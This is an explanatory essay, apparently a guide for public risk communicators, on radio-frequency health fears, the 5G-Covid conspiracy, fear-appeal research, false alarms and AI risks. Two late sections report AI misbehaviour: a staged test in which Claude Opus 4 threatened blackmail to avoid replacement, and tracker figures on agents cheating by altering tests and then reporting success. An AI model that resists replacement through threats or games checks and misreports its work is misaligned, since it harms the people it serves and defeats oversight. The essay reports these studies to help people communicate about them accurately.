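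An agency could test the advice with three groups. The first would read only a description of the fraud, the second would also read the code-word tip, and the third would read, in place of the tip, advice to hang up and call the relative back on a number they already have. Two weeks later, the agency would ask people what they had done. If the tip raised the share who had agreed on a code word from 10% to 15%, the agency would need about 680 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

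The questions should also check for false confidence. In the phone studies, people felt more able to reduce their exposure, but nobody checked whether they could. A family code word fails if relatives forget it or a frightened parent doesn't ask for it, and it doesn't protect against a fake email from the bank. A good question would be what readers would do if their daughter called in tears and couldn't remember the word.

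The evidence on other possible harms from AI may be closer to that on phones in 2000. Suppose researchers suspected, but had not shown, that people who let a chatbot do all their writing gradually lose the ability to write. An agency could suggest that people write their own first drafts, say plainly that the harm is unproven, and set a date to review the advice, as Stewart's group did. It should also consider what people who depend on chatbots, such as someone with dyslexia, would lose by following the advice.

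Nothing comparable exists for a loss of control over AI. People cannot make it less likely by changing how they use a chatbot at home, and a household tip would give them a false sense of control. Only official measures, such as required testing, could reduce the risk. The Innsbruck results suggest that announcing such measures may make people feel more threatened. An official who believed the risk was negligible might see that as a reason not to announce them, but no official can currently know that about AI.

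## Answering a claim that overstates the risk

Some people who receive careful advice will believe that a danger is far greater than the evidence shows. Some have read a frightening claim, and others have symptoms that began, as far as they can tell, when a mast went up next door. A communicator has to work out which part of the claim is wrong before correcting anyone.

### Feeling ill near phones and routers

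Some people get headaches, sleep badly or struggle to concentrate, and blame electromagnetic fields. They usually call this electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Researchers often call it idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields, because that name leaves the cause open. Survey estimates of how common it is vary. According to de Vocht and Röösli (2025), in *Electrohypersensitivity*, 1.5% of people in Sweden reported it in 1997, about 10% in Germany in 2004, and 13% in Taiwan in 2007, though only 4% in Taiwan five years later. Far fewer are severely ill. A counselling project in German-speaking Switzerland advertised for patients and heard from about 70 people a year.

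Many sufferers say their symptoms start within minutes, so researchers can test the claim directly. In a provocation study, a volunteer sits near a transmitter that is on in some sessions and off in others ("sham" exposure), in random order. In a double-blind study, neither the volunteer nor the researcher running the session knows whether the transmitter is on. After each session, the volunteer reports any symptoms and often guesses whether the field was on. If fields cause the symptoms, volunteers should feel worse in the sessions with the transmitter on.

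Rubin, Nieto-Hernandez and Wessely (2010), in *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')*, reviewed 46 blind or double-blind studies of 1,175 volunteers who reported being sensitive to electromagnetic fields, and found no robust evidence that the fields triggered their symptoms. *Physiological changes and symptoms associated with short-term exposure to electromagnetic fields* gives a typical result. Of 58 sensitive volunteers, 44 had symptoms with the real field and 47 with the sham. Among 92 other people, the figures were 25 and 18. The sensitive volunteers had symptoms far more often than the others, but about as often with the field off as with it on.

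The WHO commissioned a newer review, which appeared in 2024 and needed corrections soon afterwards. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) summarises the corrected version in *Spotlight on “The effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields exposure”* (2024). The reviewers used 40 experiments to make ten comparisons, covering headaches, sleep and general symptoms in sensitive people and in the general population. Every difference between real and sham exposure was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. People felt slightly worse with the field on in six comparisons and slightly better in four. The reviewers had high certainty in three of the ten results, moderate certainty in four, and low or very low certainty in three.

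Sensitive volunteers also could not tell when the field was on. A careless summary might suggest that they could, because they recognised real fields more often than other people did, but they also reported a field more often when there was none. Someone who answers "on" in 80% of sessions, whether or not the transmitter is on, will be right in 80% of the real sessions and 20% of the sham ones. If there are equal numbers of each, that is 50% overall, the same as tossing a coin.

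### Objections to the blind tests

Anyone can volunteer as hypersensitive, so a few people who react to fields could be hidden among many who don't. BfS accepts that this is possible. If one volunteer in twenty reacted, and the field raised that person's symptoms by one standard deviation, the group's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which none of these comparisons could have detected.

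Researchers can get round this by testing one person many times. Someone who guesses at random has about a 1% chance of being right in at least nine sessions out of ten. So researchers should expect about one in 100 volunteers to do this by luck, and would have to test that person again. Some teams have let volunteers choose the signal they react to, or have run the sessions in their homes. De Vocht and Röösli report that such tests have not identified anyone who is sensitive. Röösli also worked on the WHO review, so this is partly a defence of his own work.

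*The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* also objects that provocation studies rely on what patients feel and that laboratories may not have removed every other source of fields. Stray fields could then explain why people had symptoms in the sham sessions. But researchers have also run open sessions, in which volunteers know whether the transmitter is on. The same people who reacted in open sessions showed no effect of the field in blind ones. Stray fields would not explain that difference, because they would not depend on what the volunteers knew.

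The experiments provide much less evidence about exposure over years. For ethical and practical reasons, researchers usually can't expose people for that long, so the evidence on long-term exposure comes from observing people in daily life. Those studies have also found no link with general symptoms, but that finding is less certain.

### What expecting harm can do

If the field doesn't cause the symptoms, expecting harm may bring them on. Researchers call this a nocebo response, the opposite of a placebo effect. *Are media warnings about the adverse health effects of modern life self-fulfilling?* (Witthöft and Rubin, 2013) tested whether a frightening film could produce one. According to Discover's *How to Convince People WiFi Is Making Them Sick*, about half the participants watched part of a BBC documentary on the dangers of Wi-Fi, which the BBC later admitted was misleading. The rest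 watched a film about the security of mobile data. Everyone then put on a headband with a fake antenna and watched a Wi-Fi symbol flash on a laptop for 15 minutes.

Of the 147 participants, 82 reported symptoms that they blamed on the signal, and two asked to stop early because they felt so ill. The results only partly support the common account, in which the media made people sick. Witthöft told Discover that he had expected the film to raise symptoms overall, but it did so mainly in people who were already anxious. The experiment also had no group that sat without a headband and paid attention to their bodies, which might produce symptoms by itself.

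A newer experiment supports this caution. Verrender, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF‐EMF)*, showed 144 healthy people, mostly young, either an alarming film about wireless technology or a film about astronomy. They then openly exposed half of each group to a phone-like signal, with a meter that beeped and flashed to show the field was on. The alarming film made viewers think fields were more dangerous but did not significantly increase their symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 3,400 covering 34 symptoms, people's total rose by an average of 138 when they knew the field was on and fell by 48 when they knew it was off. The difference is clear but mild, about 5% of the scale. Because the field really was on, we cannot tell from this experiment alone whether the field or knowing about it caused the increase, but the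 blind studies make knowing the likelier cause.

In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018), Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues gave 137 people a text about Wi-Fi from the German radiation office. About half also read the office's precautionary tips, such as using a cable where possible. Everyone then sat in front of a fake router for six sessions, and 61% believed at least once that they could feel a field. Those who had read the tips did not report significantly more symptoms. They believed they felt a field in slightly more sessions, 2.1 on average against 1.5, but chance could explain the difference. People's earlier beliefs about the danger of fields predicted their symptoms much better than whether they had read the tips, partly because those beliefs shaped what they expected to feel.

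### Replying to someone with symptoms

When someone gets a headache because they expect one, it hurts as much as any other headache, so a communicator can accept everything the person says about the symptoms and still disagree about the cause.

Telling every sufferer that expecting harm causes their symptoms would also be an overstatement. *Chicken or egg?* compares that explanation with another, in which people already feel ill, look for a cause and blame the router. De Vocht and Röösli think recent work favours the second explanation. If they are right, many sufferers have an ordinary illness that a doctor should look for, and a doctor who puts the symptoms down to fear of Wi-Fi could miss it as easily as a patient who blames the Wi-Fi itself.

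A reply to a resident might read:

Your headaches are real, and it is worth seeing a doctor, because many things can cause them. In experiments, people who feel ill near routers and phones felt just as ill when the equipment was secretly off, so radio waves are probably not the cause. Expecting to feel ill can bring on symptoms, but your headaches may have another cause.

De Vocht and Röösli suggest that families and employers make reasonable allowances whatever the cause of a person's symptoms. Switching a router off at night is easy, but it may confirm the person's belief that the router was to blame, so whoever agrees to do it should say that it is for the person's comfort. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, has helped some people who are anxious about electromagnetic fields.

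### The 5G and Covid-19 theory

In 2020 a false claim about radio waves led to arson. Some people said that signals from 5G masts weakened the immune system, others that 5G was killing people and that officials had invented the pandemic to hide it. In *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues (2022) traced the first tweets to 21 January. Of the first 37 accounts to spread the idea, 27 had voiced opposition to vaccines and 5G. The contradictions between the stories did not seem to stop the idea from spreading, since all of them ended with a demand to take the masts down.

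The idea spread slowly on Twitter until late March, when Europe was entering lockdown. On 28 March someone uploaded a recording of a man who claimed to have been a senior executive at Vodafone. The *Guardian* later identified him as a pastor who had worked there in sales for less than a year. By the time YouTube deleted the recording on 2 April, tweets on the subject had quadrupled in about a week. That weekend arsonists attacked at least ten sites in Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Britain had 77 arson attacks by 7 May and 121 by 2 July, and telecoms workers there reported 273 incidents of harassment, mostly minor. The arsonists often hit the wrong masts. Vodafone told Trusted Reviews that only five of its 24 attacked masts were 5G.

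Some estimates of how many people believed the theory were also too high. In a British survey in May 2020, more than 20% agreed at least a little that 5G caused the coronavirus, but the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. A Norwegian survey with balanced answers found 2.4% agreement with a milder statement, that 5G affected the spread of Covid-19. Norway is a different country, so the gap isn't entirely due to the wording, but a communicator who repeated the 20% would have made a fringe belief look common. BBC News' *Ofcom* reports that half of British respondents had seen misinformation about the pandemic, and that half of those had seen the 5G theory. About a quarter of respondents had therefore seen the theory, but this doesn't show how many believed it.

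Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, surveyed 601 British adults online on 10 April, a week after the first attacks on phone masts. People who believed more strongly in the theory linking 5G to COVID-19 were more likely to call the mast fires justified (a correlation of 0.53) and to say they might do something similar (0.31). They also tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to approve of violence, especially if they scored high for paranoia.

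However, anger explains little of the link between belief and approval of the fires. Each extra point of belief on a 7-point scale was associated with 0.44 more points of approval, and anger accounted for only about 0.01 of those points. Average willingness to join in was 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1. The survey measured what people said about violence, and because it was done on one day, it cannot show that the belief came first, though Langguth and colleagues cite it as showing that believers are more violent. Most of the arsonists have not been identified.

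### What platforms and officials did

On 7 April Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2020), said there was no relationship whatsoever between 5G signals and the coronavirus. It added that when vandals damage a mast, people nearby may be unable to call an ambulance. This was worth adding because it gives even people who believe 5G is linked to the virus a reason to leave masts alone. The denial would have been stronger with an explanation, such as the fact that Covid-19 also spread in countries without 5G.

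Later that month Ofcom sanctioned the channel London Live for an 80-minute interview with the conspiracy theorist David Icke that left his claims largely unchallenged, and required it to broadcast a summary of the ruling. Ofcom also issued guidance to ITV after the presenter Eamonn Holmes made ambiguous remarks about 5G and the virus. It stressed that broadcasters may air views that contradict official health advice if they challenge them or put them in context. This rule is better than a ban because viewers who have already seen the claim online also hear the answer to it.

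On 5 April, YouTube announced a ban on videos that linked 5G with the virus. Twitter banned calls to attack masts on 22 April and later attached links to fact-checks. The number of tweets fell after that, but nobody can say how much the bans contributed, because interest might have faded anyway. Copies of the videos stayed up on smaller sites, Twitter users shared links to them, and some attacks on masts came months after YouTube's ban.

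Langguth and colleagues think authorities would achieve more by removing the profit from spreading fear. One British company sold a USB stick for 350 dollars as protection against 5G, and its sales depended on frightened customers. Trading standards officers took action against the company in May 2020, which seems to have worked in Britain, though this is a single case. Langguth and colleagues also advise platforms to stop recommending videos that spread such fears rather than delete them, because people may see deletion as censorship.

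### Testing a correction

Few people are convinced believers, and they are unlikely to change their minds because an authority contradicts them. Most readers of a correction are undecided or have never thought about the subject, and research in Japan found that they need different treatment from worried readers. In *Effects of website-based risk communication of radio-frequency electromagnetic fields on general public*, Yamaguchi-Sekino, Kamegai and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people three times over ten weeks and showed some of them a website about radio waves and health. Concern temporarily fell among the anxious people, who made up 16% of the sample, and temporarily rose among the non-anxious, who made up 25%.

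The researchers conclude that the website is effective, particularly for anxious people. But an agency that sent it to every household might worry more people than it calmed. The agency would do better to put the information where anxious people look for it, and to repeat it, since one visit to the site had no lasting effect on concern.

A correction also comes after the claim it corrects. Fact-checks often miss the people most likely to believe a false claim, and a claim can go on influencing people after they accept that it is false, as *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* explains. Psychologists have therefore tried warning people beforehand, which they call inoculation or "prebunking". They tell people that somebody may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened example of the misinformation and refute it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight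 Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes warnings about one false claim from warnings about a general technique, such as using emotional language to manipulate people.

Warning people about a misleading technique doesn't require predicting the next false claim. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) tested this approach on climate change. Misleading material about how far scientists agree affected what people believed, but explaining the flawed technique beforehand neutralised this effect. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) describes seven experiments with nearly 30,000 people, in which short videos made viewers better at recognising manipulation. In one experiment, which ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, the improvement was only about five percentage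 points. Recognising a technique in a quiz is also very different from refusing to share a rumour during a lockdown.

These warnings could also teach readers to distrust frightening language in general, so that they dismiss a sound report about asbestos or about an AI system that broke into somebody's email. A fair test would therefore show people true and false alarming claims and check whether they get better at telling them apart or just become more skeptical of all of them.

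### Does dismissal backfire?

Officials sometimes dismiss an exaggerated claim as too silly to answer. The best evidence against this is the experiment with invented news stories about public meetings, but the stories varied the whole atmosphere of the meeting, so scorn was only part of what made readers rate the risk higher.

Firm reassurance doesn't have the same effect. In the fake-router experiment, people who read only that Wi-Fi was safe within the limits rated it as less dangerous at the end (2.33 out of 5) than before (2.56). There was one hint that anxious people might need more than reassurance. They developed more symptoms than calm people when they read only the reassuring text, but fewer when they also read the tips. Boehmert and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they had tested twelve such combinations, so this result could easily be due to chance.

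A direct test of whether courtesy helps would compare respectful and mocking versions of the same correction, given to people who believe a false claim. Until someone runs that test with people who blame phone masts for their illness, the case for courtesy rests partly on indirect evidence and partly on decency. The case for answering the question is stronger, because a bare "there is no link" gives a worried person no way to check it.

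### Correcting a figure about AI

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, in greater Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. The writer Andy Masley challenged the figure that November. Hao acknowledged that it came from a mix-up between litres and cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000, and corrected it.

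Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. The plans allowed the data centre up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each of them would be using about a sixth of a litre a day, less than a glass of water. With the right unit, each resident uses about 166 litres a day, which is ordinary for a household with running water. So at its maximum the data centre would have used about as much as all the residents together. Masley thought its actual use would be nearer a fifth of theirs.

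A critic could correct the figure by saying that it was a thousand times too high and stopping there. Readers might then assume that the water use was trivial, which would be a new mistake. A correction that keeps the true part might read:

At its maximum, Google's planned data centre could have used about as much water as the 88,000 people of Cerrillos. An earlier figure was a thousand times higher because of a mix-up between litres and cubic metres. Residents still had good reason to object, because this was a large new demand in a region short of water. In 2024 Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

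This concerns one site. It doesn't show that data centres use a worrying share of a whole country's water, or that they don't.

### A staged test reported as real

In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of safety tests on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the replacement shared Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

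TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline. The article explained that the company was fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline could believe that a real engineer had been threatened. The researchers had also designed the situation so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic said that when the model had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge. The 84% figure therefore comes from one artificial situation.

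But "it was only a test" is too dismissive. Anthropic later ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and models from all of them sometimes behaved as badly. It also compared the runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation seemed real with those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the former and under 7% of the latter, so playing along with an obvious fiction doesn't explain the result. A fair correction would be:

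In a test with an invented company, researchers left the model few ways to avoid being replaced, and it usually chose blackmail. It did not threaten a real person. Models from other developers have also chosen blackmail in similar tests. These tests show that the models can blackmail someone, but not how often they would do so outside a test.

In 2025 a communicator could reasonably have added that most alarming stories about AI models came from staged tests. Saying so now would mislead people, given the real incidents Bengio described to the Security Council.

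## Warning about a risk that people underrate

People who still believe that AI models misbehave only in staged tests will worry less than the evidence warrants. Correcting this belief means raising their concern, but only as far as the evidence supports. Officials who dealt with radio waves had little practice at this because they spent most of their effort calming people. Their closest experience to this was with mobile phone handsets.

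### The phone at the ear

People tend to fear masts more than their own phones, even though surveys find that they recognise a phone at the ear as a strong source of exposure when they see it in a drawing. A parent who campaigns against a mast while their teenager makes long calls with a phone at the ear is focusing on the weaker source. The parent underrates the exposure from the phone, although nobody has shown that this exposure does harm.

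Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, wanted instead to give precautionary tips without worrying anyone. They suspected that readers underestimated how well the tips worked, and that some found it contradictory for an agency to report no harm and then advise caution. So they wrote a passage to address each problem and tested both on 1,717 Australian adults, randomly divided into six groups.

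One group read nothing. The others read that health authorities knew of no established harm from phones within the legal limits. Four of these groups also read tips, such as using a headset, and some of the four also read one or both of the new passages. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how dangerous the fields from a phone were during a call.

| What people read | Danger without precautions | Danger with precautions |
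|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.30 | 3.08 |
| Basic text | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| Basic text and tips | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| The same, and why the agency gives tips | 4.49 | 3.01 |
| The same, and how well the tips work | 5.05 | 3.03 |
| Tips and both passages | 5.03 | 3.08 |

The passage on how well the tips work explained that fields weaken quickly with distance. A phone at the ear is about 2.5 centimetres from the brain. Holding it 10 centimetres from the ear puts it 12.5 centimetres away, five times as far. Because intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, exposure drops to about a twenty-fifth, which the passage gave as a 96% reduction. It also said that during calls most exposure comes from phones, not masts. *Technology Communication* (2016), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gave a more striking example of the same rule, in which moving the phone from one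 centimetre to ten cuts the absorbed power to about a hundredth. The participants did not see this example.

People who read the passage believed more strongly that the tips worked (5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.64 for the tips alone). But careful calls seemed no safer to them than to the other groups, and careless calls seemed more dangerous by half a point (about a third of a standard deviation). The tips alone made no significant difference.

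According to KIT, people mainly took the information as a sign that their phone was dangerous. The researchers inferred this without asking participants what they had concluded. The passage was also by far the longest, and length alone might worry people. But Boehmert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which information about exposure raised the perceived risk of phones and lowered that of masts, which suggests that the content mattered.

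The researchers had hoped to reassure people, so for them this was a failure, though somebody who wanted to correct a mistake about exposure could call it a partial success. The difference in rated danger between careless and careful calls grew from 1.44 points to 2.02, and readers were right to think that distance matters more than they had assumed. But the danger rating rose even though they had just read that no harm was established. A communicator who explains that a source is stronger than people think should expect many of them to conclude that it is also more harmful, even if the text distinguishes strength from harm. A better test would have people rate masts too. If fear of phones rose and fear of masts fell, readers would be moving their concern to the stronger source, but if both rose, the text would only have alarmed them.

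The study did not measure whether anyone then held the phone further away.

### Fear and something to do

For decades psychologists have studied whether frightening messages make people act. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential answer, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). It works in steps:

1. Someone who receives a warning judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
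2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the remedy. Does the advised action work, and can they carry it out?
3. If they think the answer to both is yes, they set about controlling the danger and follow the advice.
4. If not, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the messenger.

More fear helps only when people see a remedy, and otherwise it does harm. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide for health communicators, concludes that a frightening message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

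The model grew out of campaigns against well-understood dangers, such as driving without a seat belt. McMahan and colleagues (1998) tested it on an uncertain one in *The Perception of Risk Messages Regarding Electromagnetic-Fields*. They gave 251 people, all American undergraduates according to the database EMF-Portal, either a low-threat or a high-threat message about electromagnetic fields, along with a list of ways to reduce their exposure. They concluded that the model could extend to an unknown risk. But their conclusion covers only half of the model, because everyone received the list, so the experiment could not show what frightened people do when nobody offers them a remedy.

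Later research on other subjects has tested this more thoroughly. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear combined with a convincing remedy changed behaviour the most. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Each compared what people did or intended to do after a frightening message with what others did or intended to do after a milder one or none. The last column below converts each effect into the share of people in the frightened group who would score above the comparison group's average, assuming a bell-shaped spread of scores. An effect of 0, or a share of 50%, would mean that the frightening message made no difference.

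| Type of frightening message | Effect in standard deviations | Share above the comparison average |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.31 | 62% |
| States that the advised action works | 0.35 | 64% |
| Says nothing about whether it works | 0.18 | 57% |
| Casts doubt on whether it works | 0.23 | 59% |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.06 | 52% |

Telling people that the advised action works roughly doubled the effect, as the model predicts. Telling them that they were capable of doing it made no difference (the effect was 0.29 with such encouragement and 0.31 without). The model's most famous prediction, that frightening messages backfire when people doubt the remedy, did not hold on average. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy moved people slightly in the intended direction. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) had also found no circumstances in which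 frightening messages backfired. Some people may still turn away even when the average effect is positive, and half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis consisted of 18- to 22-year-olds.

Most of these studies also concerned health, where the person who reads the warning is often the one who can reduce the risk. Among AI risks, crimes against individuals are the most similar. A warning about cloned voices can suggest a family code word, and tips about phones made people feel more able to act. A warning about losing control of AI is closer to the environmental messages, which had almost no effect. That finding rests on only 11 comparisons, and Bigsby and Albarracín did not test why the effect was so small. One plausible reason is that cleaning up a river, unlike quitting smoking, takes more than one person. Someone who warns about losing control of AI can at least name a remedy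 that governments could adopt, such as outside testing, and tell readers how to support it, but should not suggest that one letter to a legislator will make anybody safe.

### What false alarms cost

A communicator who warns early will sometimes be wrong, so the cost-loss rule has to include the trust that a false alarm would lose. The best measurements of that loss come from tornado warnings, because forecasters record every warning and what followed.

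About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, and about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes get a warning. If each warned tornado had one warning, forecasters would issue about 280 warnings for every 100 tornadoes. Seventy of those warnings would come before a tornado and 210 would be false alarms. The remaining 30 of the 100 tornadoes would strike without warning. The National Weather Service points out that it could easily cut false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but more tornadoes would then go unwarned.

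Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States by the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after controlling for other factors. They also estimated that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

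Surveys have found less evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, about a quarter of them in mobile homes, where tornadoes are deadliest. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning. They also found that the actual ratio was unrelated to how many false alarms people thought they had experienced, but people took less protective action where false alarms were more common. Most of the earlier hurricane and flood studies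 they review found no loss of response.

These results are hard to reconcile. Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's accounts of what they did, but regions with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that an analysis misses. Lim's survey had little variation in false alarm ratios. The average county ratio was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants, every warning in their county over five years had been false. False alarms probably cause some deaths, but people still respond to warnings when three out of four are false, so the effect seems much weaker than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

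People may tolerate false tornado warnings because each warning gives a place, a time and instructions, and sheltering usually takes a few minutes. Warnings about AI often have none of these features. A warning to watch for a particular fraud this month could have all of them, so an agency could probably be wrong about such warnings fairly often without losing much trust. Halting a whole industry would be far more disruptive, and the tornado studies give little idea how much trust people would lose if a demand to do so turned out to be unnecessary.

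People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues found that some residents counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, while others counted any event that didn't happen as forecast. Someone who warns about AI can avoid part of this argument by saying in advance what would count as the event and by when. Giving a probability also helps. A forecaster who gives four separate dangers a 25% chance each should expect about three of them not to happen. People can check the forecaster's whole record if the probabilities were published, but if the forecaster wrote only that each danger "could happen soon", people will remember three warnings that didn't come true.

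### Does talk of extinction help or distract?

Some researchers object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks without lowering their concern about present harms.

So one person can worry about both. But the objection also concerns newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, and an experiment on individual readers cannot show what happens there. Participants read only a few headlines, so the experiment also cannot show whether years of such coverage would wear people out, as critics of extinction campaigns expect.

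A public lecture is a longer and more personal kind of warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

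The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% over the hour-long event. The rise was this large partly because people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, which meant the median could move only in large steps. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they arrived with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask respondents to assume unimpeded development. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both questionnaires, and those who left early or skipped the second one may have been less convinced.

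The study had no control group, so the speaker's arguments may not explain the whole change. Some people may have given a higher answer because it seemed expected after an hour in that room, although the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this. Kestin was also the moderator, and Soares was the speaker and has a book to promote.

Communicators can still learn from how the audience responded. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares take the increased confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But newcomers would probably also feel surer after a persuasive talk that was wrong, since they are the least able to notice what the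 speaker left out.

In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign people to watch the recording of the event, an equally long talk by someone who expects AI to remain manageable, or something unrelated. A month later, they would ask everyone what they believed and what they had done. If each talk moved newcomers towards its speaker's view by a similar amount, the experiment would have measured how persuasive an hour with an expert is, not which speaker was right. That would be a reason to show newcomers both talks.

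### Forecasters expected too little

Some people are calm about AI because they doubt it will soon be able to do much. A record of past forecasts may be more useful to them than a frightening scenario. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

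Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These forecasts are about what AI can do and how much people pay for it, not about harm. A model that solves hard mathematics problems could help an attacker break into a computer network or help a defender repair it, and Todd's scores don't show which will happen more often. The scores do weaken one common reason for calm, the belief that dangerous abilities must be many years away because most forecasters say so. But they cover a single 18-month period, and forecasters who have been too low may now overcorrect, so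 a communicator should not simply add a few years' progress to every prediction.

A fair public statement would be: "Over the past 18 months AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, so dangers that depend on more capable AI could arrive sooner than they predicted." The word "could" is needed because an ability can exist for some time before anybody uses it to do damage.

### Turning a cheating rate into a warning

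In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own tests of AI agents. One measure is how often an agent cheats on its task, for example by changing the test meant to check its work. Across 25 scenarios, the rates varied greatly.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
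| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A newspaper could report that AI agents cheat up to 63% of the time, and a company could reply that the best one cheats in fewer than 1% of runs. Both statements would be true, but a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge most of the models. An average would also mislead, because the five rates above average about 25% and none of them is close to that.

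The rates also depend on the scenarios. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all 25, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the others. In the second case, a user who needed that one task would see far more cheating than everyone else. Safety tests usually give an agent an opportunity to cheat, so everyday rates may well be lower. They could also be higher, because some models behave better when they recognise a test.

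A public warning therefore has to give the range, what Gray Swan counted and where the numbers come from. It should also say what a user can do, and the advice has to suit the danger. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check, since an agent that altered a test may also report that everything passed. Users need something that the agent couldn't change. An accountant can compare a few figures with the original invoices, and a programmer can run tests that the agent never had access to. The warning might read:

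AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision, sometimes cheat instead of doing the work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported that agents cheated in its own tests, which covered 25 scenarios, at rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates in everyday use may differ. Before relying on an agent's work, people can find out which model it uses and check the result against something the agent could not change, such as their original documents. They can also limit its access to the files and accounts it needs.

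The warning leaves out how much damage the cheating does, because the rates don't measure that. The damage could range from an afternoon wasted on a bad summary of meeting notes to a death caused by a wrong dose calculation in a hospital's software. An agency that writes for a particular profession should add an example from that profession's work, without implying that it has happened.

The warning also says that checking is worthwhile, without promising that it will catch everything. Research on frightening messages supports telling people that an action works, but communicators can say so only as far as it is true. Checking a few invoices will expose an invented total but may miss a subtler trick.

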